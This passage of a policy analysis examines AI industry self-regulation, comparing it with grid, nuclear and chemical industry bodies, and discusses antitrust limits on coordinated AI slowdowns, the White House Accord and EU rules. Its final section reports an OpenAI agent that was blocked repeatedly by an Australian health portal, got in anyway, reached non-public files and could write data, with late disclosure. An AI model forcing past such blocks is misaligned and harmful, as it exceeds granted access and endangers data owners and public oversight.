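Reinstating federal supervision would require a capable supervisor. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations, which explains why an earlier draft put an AI body under an agency whose expertise is in brokers. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A supervisor that small would depend on the industry body for most of its information.

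Kahn's description of the law is too narrow, because Congress has created a similar arrangement for electricity. American utilities set up a reliability council in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, and its standards for running the grid were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Congress responded in 2005 by letting the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certify a body to write and enforce mandatory standards, and the commission chose the utilities' own organization. The standards became binding in 2007, with large daily fines for violations.

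Hassabis proposes that AI tests follow the same path, from voluntary to compulsory. That change took the utilities 39 years and a second major blackout. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary standards but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Without a date or a trigger, companies that benefit from voluntary rules could keep saying that the tests weren't ready. But the electricity case also suggests that the early work was useful, because Congress could quickly make binding the standards that engineers had already written.

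### How nuclear operators policed one another

Nuclear power probably provides the most successful example of companies inspecting one another without compulsory membership. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against every plant, which Askell and colleagues would call a shared downside.

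INPO sends a team of its own staff and specialists from other companies to each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work for a couple of weeks and then rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives see how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, so a poor rating embarrasses them in front of peers who understand what it means. A poor rating also costs money, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

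Rees describes how this pressure worked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. A regulator would have found it difficult to remove them, but peer pressure did so only after the NRC had closed the plant.

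Safety improved. US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and about one each per year by the mid-1990s. The NRC was also tightening its requirements in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

AI companies resemble nuclear operators in that the public is likely to blame the whole industry for a disaster at one company. But AI companies compete directly with each other, and this difference may matter more. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were electricity monopolies serving separate areas, so an engineer from one could show another how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a competitor's methods. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who worked for no developer, and it would then lose the current expertise that makes INPO's visiting specialists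 so useful.

Secrecy involves a similar tradeoff. Operators speak frankly to INPO because its reports stay private. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, which is roughly the protection the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for in June. Private ratings worked for nuclear power partly because the NRC could form its own judgment and close a plant. An AI body with secret ratings and no such regulator behind it would be asking the public to trust companies that few outsiders could check.

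### What happened without sanctions

Chemical companies had a similar incentive and got worse results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They assessed their own progress and faced no explicit penalties under the program for falling short.

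King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program made a difference. They used the reports that American plants must file on the toxic chemicals they release, covering about 3,600 plants and 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Because members tended to be large companies, they weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

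Companies chose whether to join, so the difference might reflect which companies joined. Lenox and Nash (2003) found signs of this among four industry programs. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the label. However, a forestry program that expelled members for breaking its rules did not attract the worst performers in this way. The threat of expulsion may therefore improve a program before anyone is expelled, by discouraging companies that want only the reputation from joining.

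Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (both 2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. In one, plants owned by members released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. In the other, membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent, or three a year for every 100 plants.

The combination makes sense if companies respond mainly to harms they suffer themselves. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals mostly harms neighbors who may never trace an illness to it. If AI companies behave the same way, a voluntary body should do best on problems such as stolen models and embarrassing public failures, and worst on risks that fall mostly on outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's members cooperated readily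 on jailbreaks and copied models early on, which is consistent with that.

The American Responsible Care program began to require certification by outside auditors in the 2000s. Evidence on a related international standard, ISO 14001, suggests that audits can help even without strong penalties. A company gets an ISO 14001 certificate if an outside auditor confirms that it has a proper system for managing its effects on the environment. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American plants and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. This gives some support to the Standards Authority's reported plan to certify auditors, which is also its clearest difference from the early version of Responsible Care.

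How the auditors are paid may matter as much as having auditors at all. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

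AI companies could adopt the same rules at modest cost. Each member would pay into a common fund, and the Authority would assign auditors to developers. That would weaken an objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which compares an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. That arrangement undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article goes further and recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

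Even an independent auditor can evaluate only what a company allows it to see. According to the same article, developers currently grant access to frontier models at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The Authority could make continuous access a condition of membership, but a body with unreleased models from every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable.

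### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

In a September 13 blog post, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about which companies get to write the rules or have a say in them, and who benefits from the result. Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, so it was not rejecting safety standards altogether.

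The economic argument behind the charge is that many compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the company. Suppose testing, security and audits cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent for one earning $500 million. The larger company might even welcome the cost if it kept the smaller one out. Leading developers would also have the advantage of helping to write the tests they take, at least at first. Hassabis proposes that the body initially develop its evaluations in consultation with them and later build its own secret ones.

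The companies answer that the rules would not apply to small developers. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and wants open-source representatives on the board. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority. Lehane writes that mandatory requirements should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and that federal rules should not entrench incumbents. He also presents industry standards as a complement to law, not a replacement.

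The exemption resolves the complaint for a startup with a modest model, but not for a company in Cohere's position if it tries to catch up, because the obligations would begin just as it became a serious competitor. A staged system would reduce this problem, for instance by setting fees in proportion to revenue and publishing the testing methods so that new entrants didn't have to invent their own. The Authority could also pay for a small company's first audit from the common fund.

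Exempting everyone behind the frontier also creates a safety risk. Hassabis would keep updating the benchmarks as AI advances. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that once needed testing because it could help make a pathogen may later be exempt, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. Hassabis warned Axios that dangerous cyber capabilities could appear within 18 months in open-source models beyond any government's control. A better rule would fix the threshold for each dangerous ability until defenses improved, but it would cover more small developers over time, which would strengthen Gomez's objection.

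Government control alone would not remove the suspicion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described similar complaints in August about federal rules for evaluating models, which the White House had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish. Critics warned that Washington might be deciding in private who got a head start. In both cases, the smaller companies objected to rules they couldn't see or influence. The Standards Authority's founders could meet part of this objection before launch by publishing the draft charter and giving companies outside the founding three a vote on the rules that would bind them.

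## Antitrust law, the White House Accord and the lawsuit against the companies

Smaller rivals have called the leading developers' plans a cartel. Under American law, executives who agree with competitors to restrict what their companies sell can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI over the slowdown that Amodei had proposed six days earlier. Whether AI companies can legally coordinate on safety depends mostly on what they agree to do.

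### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement, so a developer that delays a model on its own does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then delay theirs for their own reasons.

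Judges treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se" illegal. Price fixing, dividing up customers and most plain agreements to limit output are in this category. The plaintiff has to prove only that the companies agreed, and the companies can't defend themselves by giving good reasons. Judges weigh other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
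2. The companies show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

Plaintiffs rarely get past the first step, so the choice of category often decides the case.

Judges usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards, because standards often help buyers. They have been much harder on companies that used a standard against a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. One of the companies, Allied Tube, argued that because many governments adopt the code, this was a form of lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust liability. The Supreme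 Court rejected that argument in 1988. In 1982, it had held an engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to a market leader used the society's name to suggest that a rival's boiler safety device was dangerous. The founders of an AI standards body would run the same risk if their tests failed a competitor's model for no good reason.

A sincere concern for safety is not enough to make an agreement lawful either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 and refused to consider an argument that competition itself was harmful. That decision is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown in AI, because the case for one is also that rivals who compete freely will cut precautions they would all prefer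 to keep. A judge could reply that anyone making this argument should take it to Congress.

In 1999, however, the Court sent back a ruling against a dentists' association that had restricted its members' advertising, because the lower court had not looked closely enough at whether the restrictions might have protected patients from misleading claims. AI companies would want a judge to give their agreements that closer look, rather than treat them as the Court treated the engineers.

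### Four agreements in order of legal risk

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, distinguishes exchanging technical warnings from discussing release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation. The table applies that distinction to four possible agreements. Its risk assessments are estimates, since no court has ruled on any such agreement in AI.

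| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a discovered danger | Everything about its own products | Low |
| Use common tests | Whether and when to release a model | Low, if the tests are fair and open to rivals |
| Keep a common release threshold | How to meet the threshold | Moderate, and higher if members punish one another |
| Slow development together | How to use the extra time | High |

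Sharing information about dangers has the best legal support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, stated that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures and defensive measures. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers and business plans. A warning about a jailbreak easily fits the description of technical threat information, but a report that an unreleased model has a startling new ability fits it less well, because it also reveals something about the company's plans to rivals.

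Even a group devoted to security can raise antitrust problems if it keeps something valuable from outsiders. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article hostile to the large developers, cites Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to Mythos, which Anthropic described as far beyond anything the public could use. An analysis in April argued that this exclusivity might violate Section 1.

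Common tests leave the important commercial decisions to each company. If OpenAI and Google send their models to the same laboratory and use the same test for help with pathogens, each can still ignore a bad result. A common threshold is more restrictive, because a company that fails must hold back a product it would otherwise sell. It resembles an ordinary product safety standard, such as a rule that heaters must switch off when they tip over. Judges would probably weigh its effects and ask whether it addresses a specific danger and whether outsiders can meet it. According to the newsletter, a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its competitors' models can reach the market.

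An agreed slowdown looks like a limit on output because, in antitrust law, output includes quality and new products as well as the number of units sold. Suppose four companies would each improve their chatbots every three months under normal competition, but agree to do so every six months instead. A subscriber who pays $20 a month then gets two improvements a year instead of four for the same price, even though the companies never discussed prices.

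The Justice Department took this view in 1969, when it accused the American car manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls and of jointly deciding when to install them. The manufacturers accepted a court order without a trial, so the case set no binding precedent. It also differs from AI because delaying pollution controls made the public less safe, while an AI slowdown is supposed to make it safer. But the agreement was similar, and the department treated slower technical progress as a harm to competition.

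To defend a coordinated pause, AI companies could argue that a model that doesn't attack hospitals is a better product, and that a disaster would hurt their customers along with everyone else. This argument is reasonable but would be awkward in court, because courts applying the rule of reason normally weigh benefits to competition, and most of the people a pause would protect aren't customers. The companies would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as embedded evaluators, wouldn't be enough. Their chances would improve if the pause followed a failed test, covered only the dangerous work and had an end date, as in the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

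Antitrust law conflicts more deeply with the race models, in which safety promises hold only if companies can detect cheating and penalize it. Cartels enforce their agreements in the same way, by watching one another's sales and punishing members who sell too much. A bond that a company forfeits if it releases a model early would therefore make a safety agreement more credible, but it would also look to a judge like a way to enforce a cartel. Competitors can lower their legal risk by leaving everyone free to ignore the standard, but then they have only voluntary commitments, like those they made at Seoul.

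### Missing guidance

Companies that wanted to collaborate with rivals could once consult federal guidelines issued in 2000, which set out "safety zones" where the antitrust agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One zone covered groups with no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent groups could do comparable research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably have failed the market test, but they could have cited xAI, Meta and Microsoft as the three independent groups for the research test. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal in themselves, so neither would have covered an agreement to slow down.

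The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made FTC chairman the next month, complained that this "left millions of businesses in the dark". In February 2026 the agencies began a joint inquiry into a replacement, and they took comments until May. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, recommended a threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November the Chamber asked antitrust specialists, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection, so the question was evidently still unsettled.

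The leadership of the Justice Department's antitrust division also kept changing. Omeed Assefi, then its acting head, said in April that his team was monitoring information sharing in AI but was open to "creative solutions", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). By September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was running it. A company that got a favorable response from one of these officials could not be sure that his successor would agree.

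### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei's September essay asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least permit them. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation, and Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told reporters on September 15 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. He said their talks had been going on for several weeks and compared them to the way airlines help one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

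Both can be right, because they seem to have had different agreements in mind. Common tests and incident reports probably need no waiver. A limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei also wants, probably does need one, and a waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss a limit but not adopt it. At least some of the companies may have reached the same conclusion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

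Most current and former antitrust officials who have spoken about an exemption oppose it. Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, told an audience at Georgetown University that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two Biden-era officials agreed with him. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing law already deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

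Woodward was more welcoming. He said on September 17 that the Justice Department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI, and that any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That is odd if the companies believed the law was stopping them. They may have preferred to go to Congress, which can grant much more than the Justice Department can, or been reluctant to describe a planned agreement to the people who prosecute such agreements.

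Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One is a business review, in which a company describes its plan to the Justice Department and the department says whether it currently intends to object. A court might find that reply persuasive, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a customer could still sue.

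### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers sued before any company had asked for a review. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all the other paying subscribers in the country. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their main argument. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs say this was largely how the companies made an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require, which makes subscriptions less valuable. (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.)

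The plaintiffs also claim that the talks began months earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several laboratories wrote that competition was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

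That last concession weakens some of their evidence. Competitors are allowed to lobby together, even for a law that would limit competition, and the July statement called on governments to act. Altman's reply to Amodei that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" could be a commitment or just an opinion. The promise he made in the same message was to adopt independent evaluators. Musk's suggestion of keeping new capabilities from the public may help the plaintiffs more, because withholding them would affect subscribers more directly than a slowdown in research.

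Since 2007, when the Supreme Court threw out a suit against American telephone companies, plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior that each company might have chosen for itself. Public replies on social media may not meet that standard. Lehane's account of several weeks of private talks is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows that three of the four companies were meeting before the essay appeared. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages about those meetings.

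The subscribers would then need to show harm, which may be harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in the two months after the suit, so an economist for the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost 5 million subscribers $1 a month for a year. The damages would be $60 million, which the law triples to $180 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. A court order against further coordination might matter more than damages of that size, which would not ruin any of the companies. Customers can seek such an order by showing that they are likely to be harmed in the future.

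In November, Legal 500 still listed the case as a new lawsuit. A suit filed in mid-September would normally still be in its opening stage in early December, and no court would have ruled on whether an agreement existed. The companies had not responded to the allegations when reporters first asked. Even if the suit fails, it can influence them, because a cautious lawyer will now advise executives against replying "I agree" to a rival's essay. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers jointly commit to capability limits. If the others accepted, that would be much better evidence of an agreement than anything from September.

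### One page signed at the White House

Eleven days after the suit, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the group includes xAI and Nvidia but not Microsoft or Amazon.

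Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" at length. Each company is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
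3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people

These are reasonable ways to run a company, but the newsletter AI Central complains that every large laboratory already had them in some form. It counted 308 words in the text and found no named auditors, deadlines or consequences for breaking the promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories established no common auditor or shared testing method, so each company picks its own auditor. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests why it matters who picks the auditor. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast or how far anyone may develop AI.

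When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The accord imposed no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). There may be one indirect sanction, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a signatory that advertised its four layers without having them.

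Only one sentence of the Accord requires the companies to deal with one another. In it, they agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The president also signed the Accord, so a company might hope that this sentence protects its meetings from antitrust law.

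The Accord probably doesn't protect the companies from antitrust liability, at least in court. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price. When prosecutors charged them, they argued that federal officials had known about and approved the program. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1940 because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity, the companies had not followed it, and informal approval was no substitute. The Accord isn't based on any statute that lets a president suspend the Sherman Act, and its published text doesn't mention antitrust.

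The sentence could still help the companies in smaller ways. It gives them an innocent explanation for meeting, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the meetings suggest a conspiracy. It also makes a federal prosecution less likely while Trump is in office, but the government has five years to bring a criminal case, so a later administration would have until late 2031 to prosecute over a meeting held in late 2026. The sentence helps only with standards that improve safety. A slowdown would be difficult to present as one, especially as the Accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what the subscribers' lawyers want.

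If the signatories ever discussed limits on computing power, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would be part of the discussion and could enforce the limits by restricting sales. That would make the limits more effective, but it would also make a court more suspicious.

The day after the signing, the FTC revealed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contained their models and what they disclosed after a series of incidents with AI agents. AI Central reported that the agency also planned to question METR, which had audited several of the incidents. The signatories later promised to hire their outside auditors by December 31, filling in one of the missing deadlines. Trump has considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but has not named anyone to it or explained what it would do.

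### What could protect a safety agreement

Amodei's narrow waiver would be the quickest remedy if the agencies could grant it. They can decline to sue and publish their reasons, but only Congress can take away a customer's right to sue. A waiver from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

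A statutory safe harbor would bind the courts. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. The proposal was reportedly in the annual defense bill by mid-September. The objection is that it would protect the agreements that least need it, since the agencies already tolerate most sharing of this kind. A safe harbor wide enough to cover a slowdown would invite Kanter's criticism that it would shelter a cartel, and legislators would have to define "safety" to exclude delays meant to save money on training.

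Congress has also used a milder version. Under a 1984 law that it later extended to standards organizations, research ventures that notify the agencies face ordinary damages instead of triple damages, and courts must weigh the ventures' effects. This might help the planned Standards Authority. But for standards work, the reduced damages protect the organization, not the companies that take part, so OpenAI or Google could still owe triple damages.

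Government-run meetings have the strongest precedent. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors for national defense. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would work. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

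An AI version would need an administration that wanted one, and Trump had called fears about AI's dangers "a hoax" two weeks before he signed the Accord. It would also need officials who could tell a safety measure from a commercial one, and the government's AI testing center is small. Smaller developers might object that Washington was running the cartel instead of breaking it up. Even so, this remedy addresses more of the legal difficulty than the others, because it can cover what the companies do as well as what they discuss, and it includes a party other than the companies.

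### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in the European Union, whose competition rules apply to agreements made elsewhere if the companies carry them out in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union includes limits on "technical development" among the agreements it prohibits between competitors. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. The European Commission's acting competition chief stressed this point in relation to pricing software in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The subscribers' evidence of matching public statements might therefore carry more weight in Brussels than in California, although European customers can't claim triple damages.

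EU law also has a written exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. An agreement to slow down would have trouble meeting the "indispensable" condition for the same reason it would have trouble in the United States.

A European case about diesel cars comes closest to the four agreements compared above. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, though all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission told the companies that some of their other cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software.

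## Company coordination across borders

AI companies sell the same models in dozens of countries, so any arrangement they make with one another meets many governments at once. A government can turn the arrangement into law, treat it as a reason not to legislate, lend it inspectors and penalties, or regard it as a foreign club. That gives four possible relations between company coordination and agreement among states:

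- Companies write a first draft that states later adopt.
- Company promises are a substitute that removes the pressure for law.
- Companies can agree, but the agreement works only if states back it.
- Companies from one country form a bloc that rivals abroad resist.

The expert-scored model averages the company score and the international score, so its results can't separate these possibilities. More than one may be true at once. Companies have shared jailbreaks with little help from governments, but they probably can't slow down together without that help.

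### From company frameworks to law

The safety framework is the best example of a company rule that governments adopted. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and in May 2024 the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their own. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that requires one. Those steps took 22 months, while American utilities' voluntary grid standards took 39 years to become binding.

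The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. It states these duties in general terms, and the code of practice describes in detail one way to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment.

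A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model and notifies the office of serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

The code gives rivals a common text without requiring them to make a deal. OpenAI and Google each signed in response to the Commission, without having to ask what the other would do. Each now knows that the other faces the same duties and the same regulator, so each risks less by being careful. A government caused this coordination, because the law invited competitors to help shape common rules. This approach also avoids most of the antitrust trouble that a private agreement would bring.

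About two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

Meta must still comply with the Act despite its refusal. A company that stays out must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information. By contrast, a company that ignored its Seoul promises would not have to explain itself to anyone.

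The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, it took a $500 million penalty to deter the company that gains by skipping tests. The maximum fine exceeds that amount for companies with revenue above about $17 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

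This history supports the idea that company commitments were a first draft of government rules, with two qualifications. First, governments kept the form that companies had invented but added most of what the companies had left out, such as deadlines, outside checks and fines. Second, governments influenced the draft itself. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 included the United States and China (Fox News, *Britain's King Charles III demands 'urgency' and 'unity' to address AI risk*, 2023). The signatories noted the relevance of cooperating on "common principles and codes of conduct" (Digital Watch, *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*). The companies made their Seoul promises six months later, at a summit that two of those governments hosted.

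### Australia's response to a breach

An accident gave the Australian government its reason to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent tried to get data from a government health statistics portal. The site blocked it several times, but the agent found a way in, reached non-public files and was able to write data to the server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. Investigators have found no sign that it took personal information. OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

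OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither entitled Australia to a prompt warning. The Forum's agreement covers only warnings among its members. The Seoul text mentions sharing sensitive information with companies' home governments, which for OpenAI means the US government. Under the EU's code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

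On November 10 the Australian government announced that it would make protections mandatory. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier AI companies:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. allow independent evaluation
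4. notify the government rapidly of incidents
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has also accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the breach. One is to consider changing the criminal law, which could include creating an offense for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

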